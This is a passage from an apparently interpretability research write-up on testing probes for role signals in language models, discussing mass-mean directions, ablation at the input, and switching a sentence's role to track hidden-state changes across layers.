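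A more accurate probe may do worse on this test. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the mass-mean direction pointed 62 degrees away from the difference of means. If the role vectors and token embeddings followed that example, removing the mass-mean direction from the input would leave about 89% of the length of the true difference. The model could still use what was left, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it didn't use role information.

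Later layers may transform the role signal, so the original vector may no longer be the right reference for a probe. Researchers can still switch the role of a single sentence at the input and record how its hidden states change at every layer. With ordinary tags, they would have to insert tokens around the sentence, which would also shift the text after it. A good role probe's output should change when the role is switched and the wording stays fixed, but not when only the wording changes.

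Passing this test would show that a method can find a role signal in a model that has one. An ordinary model such as gpt-oss-20b has to infer roles from tags, style and position, so it may represent them differently.
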